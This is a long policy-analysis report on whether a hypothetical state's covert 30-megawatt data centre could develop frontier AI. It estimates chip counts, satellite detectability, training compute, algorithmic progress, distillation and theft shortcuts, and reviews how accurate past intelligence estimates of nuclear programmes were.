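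Analysts also cannot treat a national smuggling total as the size of a secret state programme. Selling these chips is legal inside China, and many buyers are ordinary businesses. One broker arranged a $120 million order for a maker of electrical appliances, so large that Nvidia sent staff to check the installation. The chips in Epoch's median estimate would fill 22 sites the size of State B's, but the estimate does not measure how many went to anyone with a military purpose.

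### Rented chips and home-made chips

Epoch left out computing power that Chinese customers rent from data centres abroad, which American rules generally permit. This omission matters a good deal for a hidden programme, because the rented chips stay in a third country, in a legitimate building with a legitimate owner, and add nothing to the electricity use of the country that benefits from them. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which maps the world's large AI computing systems, also warns that a system's location does not necessarily determine who uses it. Researchers on Epoch's own mapping project, quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, admit that even a perfect analysis of a building may leave them "in the dark about who uses it".

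The cloud company knows who pays, though it may know only the name of a shell company. State A might therefore learn more about rented computing power by asking friendly governments and companies than by watching State B.

Chips a country makes itself leave no export records, but the shortage of memory limits how many it can make. Epoch AI calculated that if the Chinese company Huawei smuggled in ten times its whole domestic supply of usable high-bandwidth memory in 2028, its output would still be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* similarly estimates that if the United States sold China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

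These calculations estimate domestic chip output to assess national competition, where an error of 30,000 chips hardly matters. Somebody looking for one hidden site is trying to detect about 30,000 chips in total, so even an excellent estimate of national output can be no help in finding it.

### What a site shows from above

A data centre turns nearly all its electricity into heat, and most of the equipment that removes the heat sits outdoors. For this reason, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* identifies cooling as the feature that makes large sites discoverable. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the group finds candidate sites through news, satellite images and its earlier research, then studies the images alongside building permits and company statements and uses models to estimate power, computing capacity and cost. To estimate power, the analysts count and measure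 the chillers and cooling towers, work out how much heat they could remove, and infer how much electricity the site could be using.

Estimates based on cooling equipment are approximate even for a well-known data centre. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes Colossus, which the AI company xAI built in Memphis. Epoch's cooling model put it at between 200 and 500 megawatts, and the published figure was 300. The electrical equipment allowed a more precise estimate. One substation at the site looked about the same size as another whose capacity the local utility had published as 150 megawatts, and the utility later confirmed that the Colossus substation would also supply 150.

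State A can't count on that kind of help, because the utility serving a covert site is unlikely to publish a labelled photograph. Any announcement by State B would also be weak evidence. The same study covers a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, whose builder announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. Satellite images from earlier that month show unfinished foundations, and the steel seems to have neared completion only around August.

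Images are most useful during construction, when the foundations may show how many rows of equipment the finished hall will hold. Once the roof is on, little may be visible except parked cars. State A's analysts should therefore look first for old pictures of the industrial site, taken before anyone suspected it.

### How small a site can be and still be found

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, and that detection gets much harder below that. A 10-megawatt data centre stands out because it fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs large water-cooled equipment normally found on much bigger buildings. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, against 3 per cent of smaller ones. At 1 megawatt, the cooling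 equipment looks like that on the roof of a hospital or supermarket. At a tenth of a megawatt, about 100 chips, everything fits in a shipping container.

Much of the evidence for the 10-megawatt figure comes from Joshua Clymer, who in 2025 published a program that detects data centres in satellite images. It detected every data centre above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four below, which were 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts. The sample had no data centres between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the real threshold could be some way under 10.

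Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their number rests on this one piece of open research. The research shows that detection is possible at 10 megawatts, but it does not establish the smallest site that anyone could find, and intelligence agencies may well do better than a public program.

A second reason for caution is that recognising a data centre in a picture is much easier than finding one in a country. Suppose State B has 50,000 large industrial buildings, three of which are hidden data centres. Software that catches all three but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others will produce about 500 false alarms, and somebody has to check them. The Federation of American Scientists' study rates satellite images as poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch. It concentrates on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, because smaller ones may occupy existing buildings with no clear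 visible sign of their use.

Electricity records help a little, because data centres draw power steadily day and night, whereas most commercial buildings do not. But some factories, cold stores and cryptocurrency mines also draw it steadily. The American government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites, some as large as 500 megawatts. State B would also have to hand over its records, or State A would have to steal them.

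All of this assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a state is trying, Koopmanschap and Barten think no one can confidently rule out hidden sites of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, though a site at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. They add that researchers have hardly studied active concealment. State B's 30-megawatt site falls within that range, so State A's analysts may have been lucky to find it and should not assume they would have found another like it.

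In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page put its map's coverage at about 44 per cent of the world's AI computing power, across 86 sites. Most of the rest is presumably not hidden, so a building's absence from a public map is very weak evidence that its owner is hiding it.

### How much a determined state could divert

In *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios about advanced AI, recommends a deal in which the United States and China slow AI development and check on each other. To judge whether such a deal could work, the group had to estimate how many chips China could keep out of it across the whole country, not just at one site.

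One estimate is that a hidden Chinese programme could have between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power, with 80 per cent confidence, before the United States obtained unambiguous evidence of a violation. The estimate assumes that China begins diverting chips a year before the deal and does it competently, and that the United States is equally competent in carrying out the policies the plan recommends. Rodriguez and Cox's summary of the plan gives another assumption, that about 99 per cent of AI computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare.

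The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, so even these small percentages amount to between 200,000 and 2.8 million. The group's median is about 1.5 million, before allowing for the chance that the United States would detect the project. The covert project in the scenario has about 500,000.

The same percentages give much smaller numbers today. Epoch's figure of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents is about 3 per cent of the world's stock at the end of 2025, which implies a stock of about 22 million. A share of 0.1 to 1.4 per cent would be 22,000 to 310,000, so State B's site would be near the bottom of the range.

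The AI Futures Project thinks that China could secretly divert at most about 1.4 per cent of the world's stock, although smugglers had already moved 3 per cent. The two figures are consistent because a good deal of the smuggling came to light, and the plan assumes much closer tracking of chips than anyone was doing in 2025. The estimate also depends heavily on the word "unambiguous", since the United States might hold photographs, suspicious invoices and a defector's story and still lack unambiguous evidence. State A is in roughly that position now, because it can see a building but can't tell what it is for. Since it has no deal with State B that requires either to declare anything, it should expect State B to be able to hide more than the estimate suggests.

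### Thirty megawatts in chips

Koopmanschap and Barten's rule of thumb is 10,000 H100-equivalents for every 10 megawatts, so State B's 30 megawatts would run about 30,000. This is a reasonable central estimate. It is less than 3 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre in November 2026. Two things could change the estimate.

First, some of the electricity goes to cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI estimates that a site's total power is 20 to 50 per cent higher than the power its computers use. If the 30 megawatts State A observes is the power entering the whole site, the computers get 20 to 25 megawatts.

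The type of chip matters more. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia that uses Huawei's own chips and has about 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 megawatts of computer power. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* gives 199,000 on 237 megawatts for a Google data centre in Nebraska, and projects 904,000 on 395 megawatts by the third quarter of 2028, after Google installs newer chips. Scaling these to State B's site gives the following illustrative counts:

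| Chips like those at | H100-equivalents per megawatt | If the computers get all 30 MW | If they get 20 to 25 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horinger, 2026 | about 480 | 14,000 | 9,500 to 12,000 |
| Omaha, 2026 | about 840 | 25,000 | 17,000 to 21,000 |
| Omaha, projected for 2028 | about 2,290 | 69,000 | 46,000 to 57,000 |

State A's analysts could therefore report 30,000, with a range from about 10,000 to 70,000. The top of the range assumes the newest chips, which State A's export controls are meant to keep out of State B, and the bottom assumes that State B had to rely on home-made ones. Evidence about which chips State B managed to buy would narrow the range more than a better measurement of the power supply. Part of the 30 megawatts may run ordinary industrial machinery, in which case every figure in the table is too high.

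This estimate covers one site. If State B has three like it, the total is 30,000 to 210,000, and analysts who do not know whether there is one or three have to give a range of 10,000 to 210,000. The number of sites therefore matters as much as anything they can learn by studying the first.

Finding only one site does not show that there is only one. Suppose State A has the same chance of finding each hidden site, and that finding one does not help it find the next. The table gives the probability that it would find exactly one:

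| Chance of finding each site | If there is 1 | If there are 2 | If there are 3 | If there are 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.004 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| 25% | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

If State A is very good at finding sites, finding only one is strong evidence that there are no others. If it has a 50% chance of finding each site, finding exactly one is equally probable whether there are one or two. If the chance is only 25%, finding exactly one is more probable with three or four sites than with one. In practice, finding one site makes similar ones easier to find, because State A then knows what the site looks like or who ordered its transformers. A thorough second search that finds nothing is therefore good evidence that there are no more sites like the first.

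The supply route can lower the top of the range. Suppose, again for illustration, that State A estimates that State B has acquired 200,000 H100-equivalents by all routes, give or take 40,000, and has traced 160,000 of them to declared data centres. That leaves about 40,000 unexplained, with a range from zero to 80,000. On its own this is of little use, because it does not even establish that a hidden site exists. But State A has found one, and if it holds about 30,000 chips, at most 50,000 remain for anything else. That is enough for one more site of the same size and part of another, or for a dozen sites too small to see from above. The estimate rules out three hidden sites with 70,000 chips each.

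Together, the two methods lower the upper limit on the programme's computing power from 210,000 H100-equivalents to about 80,000. This limit covers only chips that State B has physically acquired. If the programme also rents capacity abroad, it could have more, and neither method would show it.

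## What a programme with limited resources could achieve

Analysts can check the claim that 30 megawatts is too little to train a frontier model by working out how much the site's chips could compute. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, list the H100's top speed as 989 trillion operations a second, or about $10^{15}$, where an operation is a single addition or multiplication. In tests of simple matrix multiplication the chip reached 700 to 750 trillion. Real training runs do worse, because thousands of chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory and from each other. If 30,000 chips average 40 per cent of their top speed for 90 days (of 86,400 seconds each), the total is

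$$30{,}000 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \times 90 \times 86{,}400 \approx 9 \times 10^{25} \text{ operations}$$

On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year had taken fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train. Anthropic has confirmed that this figure includes the later stages of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. So in about three months State B's site could do as much arithmetic as a leading company used to train most of its individual models that year.

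The word "most" matters because Anthropic's largest models may well have taken more, as Vladimir Nesov, who estimates how much computing power training takes, pointed out in a reply to backslashN. He considers a figure of $3 \times 10^{26}$ operations for Claude Fable 5, which would take the site nine or ten months. After the announcement, he also halved his estimate for the smaller Claude Opus 4 models, from about 50,000 H100s' worth of computing power to about 25,000. An analyst who had relied on his earlier figure would have judged State B's site too small for a model that, on his new figure, it could train.

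The same run would total about $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations on 10,000 chips, the low end of State A's range, and about $2 \times 10^{26}$ on 70,000, the high end. If the chips are made domestically, they may average less than 40 per cent of their top speed. Blablová and Rahman describe Huawei's software as unstable and poorly documented. As of mid-2025, Huawei had disclosed training runs on only several thousand of its chips.

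### What the sum leaves out

Most of the computing used to develop a model goes into the steps before the final training run. Josh You of Epoch AI reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. State B's 90-day run uses about 65 million chip-hours, which would cost $130 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. That is a little over 1 per cent of Anthropic's spending that quarter. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since much of Anthropic's money pays for serving customers, which State B doesn't need to do. But some of the rest goes on experiments and failed runs, which State B can't avoid.

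The programme is constrained because its one site has to do everything in turn. Four 90-day runs would fill a year, leaving State B no time to use the chips for anything else. If experiments take half the year, there is time for only two runs, and a bad failure in one would leave a single attempt.

Developers have also shifted computing towards the later stages of training. They first train a model to predict text (pretraining) and then improve it in other ways, chiefly through reinforcement learning, in which software rewards the model's successful attempts at tasks. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites estimates that pretraining's share of the computing done by Anthropic and its rival OpenAI fell from 67 per cent in early 2024 to a projected 7 per cent in late 2026, while the share of the later stages rose from 5 to 55 per cent. The later stages need specialised data,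 such as programming problems with automatic tests, rather than text copied from the internet, and they need people who know how to design the rewards.

State B would not need many people. Qian notes that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese company, had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025. But if a programme depends on a hundred good people, losing ten may hurt it badly. State B would also have to recruit its staff in secret.

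A finished model also needs chips to run. Anthropic examined more than 30,000 AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) working at the same time on its research and engineering, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). The company estimates that Claude has led 26 per cent of its AI research and development since August. State B would like that kind of help too, but it can't train its next model on chips that are running agents. Any attack it planned would also tie up chips, since searching thousands of foreign networks for weak points takes many copies of a model running at once.

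### Better methods

The computing needed for a given ability falls quickly as developers find better designs and training recipes, though everything so far has assumed that it stays the same. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, reports that the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which is close to a threefold fall each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts the yearly fall at about sixfold.

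Ho and colleagues began by combining scores from 38 tests into a single number for each model's ability. They then assumed that

$$C = k \ln F + b$$

where *C* is ability, *F* is the number of operations used in training, *k* is how much ability extra computing buys, and *b* is the quality of the methods. To find *k* they looked at three families of Llama models, because models within a family share a recipe and differ mainly in how much computing went into them. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. A year of better methods is therefore worth a factor of $e^{0.297/0.168}$, which is about 6.

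This estimate is fragile because the three families give quite different values of *k*, and the resulting range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold a year. An online essay, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, disputes it, arguing that improvements to the core learning method have added up to less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30 per cent a year. Part of the disagreement is over what to count, since the essay puts other advances, such as the ability to handle longer texts, in separate categories.

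The choice of figure makes a large difference to State B. Suppose a model took $10^{26}$ operations in December 2026, and State B's 30,000 chips try to match it a year later:

| Yearly fall in computing needed | Operations needed a year later | Days on State B's site |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | $7.7 \times 10^{25}$ | 74 |
| 3-fold | $3.3 \times 10^{25}$ | 32 |
| 6-fold | $1.7 \times 10^{25}$ | 16 |
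| 50-fold | $2 \times 10^{24}$ | 2 |

On any of these figures, State B could copy a year-old model if it knew the methods. Catching up with the leaders is harder, because they use the new methods too and keep buying chips. Ho and colleagues estimate that ability at the frontier rises by about 0.55 units a year, of which about 0.3 units come from better methods with no extra computing. If State B's site never grew, it would fall five or six months further behind each year, even if it learned each new method as soon as the leaders did. The frontier may also be speeding up. The research group METR concluded in November 2026 that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

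A small programme could get ahead this way only by discovering something the leaders had missed. That isn't impossible, because a good method can beat a bigger model. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports scores Kaplan published for two OpenAI models on Anthropic's version of an index of general ability. GPT-4.5 was clearly better than o3 at predicting text, which usually indicates a larger pretraining effort. Yet it scored 137 on the index, against 149 for o3, which had much more reinforcement learning. But OpenAI made both models, and it had plenty of chips to experiment with.

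### Copying the leaders

State B could also skip much of the discovery by copying a stronger model through distillation, which can be done through ordinary accounts with a foreign AI service. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing this on a large scale. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* lists some of the figures, including 151 million exchanges with Claude that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba in September 2026.

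American companies have made distillation harder by hiding their models' full reasoning. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that this and other defences cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, but it expects distillers to find ways round them. When a model writes software, customers can still see the code and most of the actions the model took, and distillers can run the code to check that it works. Resellers in China also provide access to American models through foreign addresses.

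Distillation gives State B something close to the abilities of the best model it can query, for much less than the cost of building that model. It rarely puts the copier ahead, though it could in a field like programming, where State B could use the copied answers as a starting point for its own reinforcement learning. Distillation also carries a risk for a covert programme that ordinary companies can ignore, because millions of queries leave a record with a foreign company, which may show it to State A.

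One kind of theft is stealing a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, which lets the thief run the model at once. If State B stole the weights of a frontier model, the calculation at the start of this section would no longer matter, because State B would need chips only to run the model. It might even have the model before the public did, since American companies often keep their best models to themselves for months. But the company would still have its copy and would probably be training the next model, so the stolen weights might put State B ahead of everyone except that company for a while.

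Stolen methods are less useful at first but more useful later. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe them as the capacity to build frontier AI, which a thief can apply to one model after another. They are also hard to protect, because some of the most valuable ideas are short enough to pass on in a conversation. But they are little use to a thief without the chips, data and engineers to apply them, and State B is short of chips at least.

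Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, told an American congressional commission that companies whose models find software flaws have backlogs of thousands of unfixed ones. State B could steal these lists instead of a model, and they would help it break into foreign networks whether or not its site could train a model of its own.

The cheapest option is to download a model whose weights its developer has published. An entry dated October 2026 in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the best of these six to seven months behind the leading closed models at finding and exploiting security flaws. State B could therefore match last spring's leading closed models at hacking today, without training anything. If the site exists to translate messages or sort photographs, it could probably do that with a downloaded model, some extra training on its own material and a small part of its 30,000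 chips. A published model can't put State B ahead in general, because every other state can download it too, but adding secret military data could still make it the best in the world at some narrow task.

All four shortcuts depend on someone else reaching an ability before State B does. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) models how the cost of reproducing an ability falls after it is first demonstrated, as hardware, methods and knowledge spread. In this model, controls such as export limits delay others from acquiring the ability but do not prevent it permanently.

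### What DeepSeek did and what people thought it had done

DeepSeek is the best-known case of a developer getting more from its chips than outsiders expected. It released V3 in December 2024 and R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, in January 2025. Both were competitive with leading American models on several tests. DeepSeek reported that V3's final training run took about two months on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. It estimated the run's cost at $5.6 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

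The research firm SemiAnalysis then estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of that generation, which it shared with the hedge fund that founded it, and had spent about $1.6 billion on servers.

The two accounts don't conflict. The final run used about 4 per cent of the chips in SemiAnalysis's estimate. Renting all 50,000 for the same two months at the same price would have cost about $136 million. The rest of the difference arises because the $5.6 million is two months' rent, while the $1.6 billion is the cost of buying servers that last for years. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that DeepSeek had said its figure excluded earlier research and experiments. Those who took the $1.6 billion as proof that DeepSeek had lied and those who thought the whole programme had cost $5.6 million both wrongly assumed that the smaller figure covered everything.

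Many people made the second mistake. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* reports that the investor Marc Andreessen called the release AI's Sputnik moment, that Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in one day, and that "everyone was saying" China had caught up. Three of the inferences people drew were wrong.

With $6 million, a newcomer could perhaps have repeated the last two months of DeepSeek's work, if DeepSeek had first told it everything it had learned from the earlier experiments. That would not have been enough money for a newcomer to build a frontier model on its own.

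The low cost of DeepSeek's final training run was less of a break with the past than some claimed. If the computing needed for a given ability falls three- to sixfold a year, a developer should be able to match a year-old model with between a sixth and a third of the computing. DeepSeek was ahead of that trend, though probably not by much. It may also have benefited from other companies' spending, since OpenAI has accused it of training on the outputs of OpenAI's models.

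The third was that matching some American models on some tests meant catching up and keeping up. Almost two years later, the best Chinese models were still about half a year behind.

A 2,048-chip run needs only about 2 megawatts, too little for satellites to find reliably. A fleet of 50,000 chips needs about 50 megawatts, which satellites probably would find unless DeepSeek had spread the chips over many buildings. An analyst who looked for the final run would have missed DeepSeek, but one who found the fleet might have estimated DeepSeek's ability fairly well. State B's site has 30,000 chips, so it is closer in size to DeepSeek's whole fleet than to its final run.

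### The case that computing power still binds

Anthropic's policy paper on competition with China, *2028* (2026), argues that better methods multiply the value of computing power but can't replace it, contrary to what many people concluded from DeepSeek. It reasons that finding better methods takes experiments, which need chips, so a developer with more chips finds more methods and gains more from each. The paper adds that even distillation needs some minimum of computing power to work well, and that Chinese executives name the shortage of chips as their main constraint.

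The evidence from late 2026 mostly supports this. ChinaTalk takes Epoch's average gap of about seven months between Chinese and American models and adds two months for models that American companies have built but not released. 80,000 Hours puts the gap at six and a half months and the United States' AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that the gap could grow to nine months as export controls and the crackdown on distillation took effect.

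The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has tried to explain the size of the gap. According to ChinaTalk, it estimates that a sixteenfold advantage in computing should by itself produce a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation recovers about half of that. Ho and colleagues' figures give a similar answer by a different method. Sixteen times the computing is worth $0.168 \times \ln 16 \approx 0.47$ units of ability, and at 0.55 units a year the frontier gains that much in about ten months. (Their different values of *k* give seven to twelve months.) If these numbers are roughly right, computing power still matters a great deal, and the observed gap looks small mainly because Chinese companies copy.

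The estimates in months deserve more weight than the gap on any one test, because they use many tests of different difficulty. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* gives some evidence of a smaller gap. It reports Bloomberg Intelligence's finding that DeepSeek scored 81.1 on a test called LiveBench in October 2026, against 83.4 for Anthropic's model. The gap had been 15 per cent earlier in the year. But a percentage on one test doesn't translate into months. Scores bunch together as models approach the top of a test, so a large difference in ability can show up as two points.

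Anthropic has a commercial interest in the argument. It sells models in competition with cheaper Chinese ones, and the stricter export controls and action against distillation it recommends would hold back its rivals. Nvidia has the opposite interest. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that China was "right behind us" while he was lobbying for permission to sell chips there. An analyst should discount both somewhat. Kaplan's disclosure is more believable because it is awkward for his own company. It suggests that a rival could train a good model with fewer chips than the public had supposed. One reader of backslashN's post drew that conclusion, writing that covert projects must be easier than the AI Futures Project had assumed in its plan for a deal between the United States and China.

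### An illustrative chance of success

State A needs to turn all this into a number it can use. Suppose the site is meant to develop frontier AI, and that it succeeds if within a year it produces a model no more than about six months behind the best one anywhere.

The frontier will have moved by then. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next, larger model will take about $1.5 \times 10^{27}$ operations, about 16 times what State B's site can do in 90 days. By the reasoning above, that leaves State B about ten months behind if its methods are equally good. If copying closes half of that gap, State B ends up about five months behind, which barely counts as success. So State B can succeed, but only if nearly everything goes well.

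Three things have to go well, and the probabilities here are illustrative. State A gives an 80 per cent chance that State B gets its chips working together and completes a large run within the year. If it does, there is a 50 per cent chance that its staff, data and methods are good enough to get a result close to what the leaders would get from the same computing. If they are, there is a 75 per cent chance that distillation, theft or published models make up enough of the remaining distance. The product is

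$$0.8 \times 0.5 \times 0.75 = 0.30$$

The middle figure is the least reliable because State A can see little of the people and their methods. Lowering that figure from 50 per cent to 30 reduces the answer to 18 per cent, and raising it to 70 increases the answer to 42 per cent.

As a rough check, Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* counted five companies in mid-2026 that had been able to spend the billions of dollars a cutting-edge model requires, and judged that the spending had not brought success to three of them. Two successes in five is a poor record for companies with far more chips than State B. But they were trying to lead, and State B would only need to follow closely to succeed.

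The 30 per cent estimate depends a good deal on the definition of success. If State B had to overtake every other developer within a year, the chance would be a few per cent at most, and nearly all of it would depend on State B making a discovery that nobody else had made. If it had to match only the best models of a year earlier, the chance would be well over half. If State A learned that State B had stolen the weights of a current frontier model, it should drop this calculation and work out how many copies of that model 30,000 chips can run.

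## How accurate past judgements of secret weapons programmes were

The 30 per cent chance of success applies only if State B built the site to develop frontier AI. State A's analysts also need to estimate the probability that it did. They first need starting odds, which are the probabilities they give to each explanation for the site before weighing specific evidence such as who guards it or who works there.

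Suppose a clue is ten times as probable if the site is for frontier AI as it would be otherwise (a likelihood ratio of ten). An analyst who had put the probability that the site is for frontier AI at 1 per cent should raise it to 9 per cent, and one who had put it at 50 per cent should raise it to 91 per cent. Both reasoned correctly from the same clue, and they disagree only because their initial estimates differed.

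An analyst could base starting odds on how often similar suspicions turned out to be right, but nobody has such a record for hidden AI programmes. The best-studied record is for nuclear weapons, because American and British agencies spent decades writing formal estimates of which countries wanted them. Governments have since released many of these estimates, and historians now know fairly well which countries tried to build the weapons.

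Measuring the accuracy of probability judgements requires many of them. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, gives the example of a general who claims a 70 per cent chance of winning a battle and then loses. Nobody can tell from that one loss whether the general judged badly or was unlucky. If a hundred generals say 70 per cent and only forty win, the generals as a group are overconfident.

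### Scoring the nuclear estimates

*Separating isotope facts from fallacies* (Bollfrass, *Intelligence and National Security*, 2021) compared how American, British and West German agencies judged India and Argentina from the 1960s to the 1980s. The two countries looked alike from outside. Both had ambitious civil nuclear industries, were interested in "peaceful" nuclear explosions and refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. India tested a device in 1974 and eventually built an arsenal, while Argentina probably never intended to build one.

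Bollfrass counted only complete assessments that an agency or government body had issued in its own name to senior decision-makers, and compared each with what historians have since learned. A minority were clear overestimates. The agencies usually described a country's current ability correctly, and they said they did not know its intentions far more often than they said they did not know its ability.

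Foreign analysts both overestimated and underestimated India's nuclear weapons programme. In October 1964, days after China's first nuclear test, American analysts thought India would more likely than not decide to build weapons within a few years, and that it could have about a dozen by 1970. India had no such arsenal for another two decades. In 1969 British analysts thought it unlikely that India would start a weapons programme within five years. They promised at least six months' warning of a full test, though they said India could prepare a mere demonstration in secret. India's test of May 1974, which it called peaceful, came without warning.

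Western agencies did not foresee India's nuclear test largely because they assumed that India would not use plutonium from a reactor Canada had supplied under safeguards. India had said openly that it did not think a peaceful underground explosion would break its agreements. British analysts had considered that India might evade the safeguards, but they cut this from the version of their assessment that they shared with allies.

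Bollfrass tested three ideas about where such errors come from:

- *Analysts exaggerate when they think a country has a rival who is also seeking the bomb.* This was partly true of India, whose rivals were China and Pakistan, and not of Argentina.
- *Arms-control commitments help analysts.* They mostly did. A refusal to sign marked a country as worth watching, and international inspectors supplied useful facts, although analysts trusted India's promises to its suppliers too much.
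- *More information makes judgements more accurate.* It improved descriptions of reactors and plutonium stocks, but more reports about intention did not reliably give a clearer picture.

Bollfrass covered a wider set of Cold War estimates in an earlier article for Good Authority, a political science site. American and British estimates were right well over 90 per cent of the time, and continental European ones about half the time. Since the 1960s, underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates.

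Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount found the opposite tendency in "Misestimation", published in the same journal in 2014. An early conference version, *Misunderestimation* (2006), examined American estimates of sixteen of the twenty-five states that scholars believe tried to build nuclear weapons. The United States had overestimated these programmes more often than it had underestimated them or got them right, mainly for reasons connected with its own policy. Koch's magazine article about Montgomery's research, *Weapons grade*, puts the number of overestimates at nine.

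One of Montgomery's examples in 2010 was North Korea. American warnings about its uranium enrichment had grown more ominous in the early 2000s as relations worsened, but he thought the evidence for an enrichment programme was weak. That November, North Korea showed a visiting American scientist a modern enrichment plant. The warnings may still have exaggerated the programme's size in 2002, but they look more accurate now than when Montgomery assessed them.

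Miller (2021), in *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, scored American estimates from 1957 to 1966 of whether particular countries wanted nuclear weapons or would seek them, usually within ten years. An estimate counted as right if it put the probability of an event above 50 per cent and the event happened, or below 50 per cent and it did not. Miller excluded 54 estimates as too vague to score because they relied on words like "could" and "might", leaving 199. The counts in the *Online Appendix for "Learning to Predict Proliferation"* add up to 156 estimates that were right, 26 that were too high and 17 that were too low.

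| Study | What it scored | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bollfrass, wider count | Cold War estimates by American, British and German agencies | American and British over 90% right; since the 1960s, ten too low for each one too high |
| *Misunderestimation* | American estimates of 16 states' weapons programmes | 9 of 16 too high |
| Miller | 199 American judgements of countries' nuclear intentions, 1957–66 | 78% right, 13% too high, 9% too low |

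These results differ partly because the studies counted different things. Montgomery and Mount chose states that had probably tried to build a bomb and asked whether the United States had judged their progress correctly. Miller's list includes countries like Denmark, where analysts could easily be right by predicting that there would be no bomb.

Bollfrass and Montgomery both trace many of the errors to analysts' existing assumptions, which more data alone would not have corrected. Both also think the agencies neglected politics inside the countries they studied. Bollfrass found that analysts rarely examined elections, factions or budgets as rigorously as they examined reactors, and Montgomery recommended that they put more effort into studying domestic politics.

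### Analysts who did worse than a fixed answer

By Miller's counts, the analysts were right 49 per cent of the time in 1957 and 1958. Someone who answered "no" to every question, without reading any intelligence, would have been right 58 per cent of the time. Between 1960 and 1966 the analysts were right 87 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for always answering "no".

In the early years, the analysts expected far too many countries to want nuclear weapons. They wrongly thought that Belgium, Canada, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Sweden and West Germany were seeking them, and made this mistake at least twice for each country. They were also much too confident. Only 6 of the 14 judgements they treated as certain in 1957 and 1958 were correct, compared with 29 of 31 in the 1960s.

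Miller attributes the improvement in estimates to learning from early failures and gives reasons to doubt other explanations. American spy satellites began flying in 1959, but they mostly photographed countries other than those for which estimates improved. President Kennedy made the subject a higher priority, but accuracy had already risen by 1960, before he took office.

State A's analysts are in the position of the Americans in 1957. They have no history of judging hidden AI programmes and then finding out whether they were right.

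General experience in security work does not seem to prevent misjudgements. Friedman analysed more than 60,000 judgements by national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners, and found the officials overwhelmingly overconfident and especially prone to false positives. Two minutes of training improved their performance significantly, so State A could at least give its analysts similar training. Analysts may also lean towards the worst case on purpose. *Watching the Bear*, a CIA book about the agency's analysis of the Soviet Union, explains that analysts thought an underestimate could bring defeat, while an overestimate would only lead to more protection than necessary.

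### The German bomb project

Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. Germany had first-rate physicists, including Werner Heisenberg, and it soon controlled uranium mines in Czechoslovakia and a Norwegian plant that made heavy water, which some reactors use. Scientists in Britain and the United States, some of them refugees who knew the German physicists personally, concluded that Germany could build a bomb and assumed it was hurrying to do so. In August 1943 Hans Bethe and Edward Teller, who were helping to design the American bomb at Los Alamos, warned their director that Germany might have material for a number of bombs by the end of the year.

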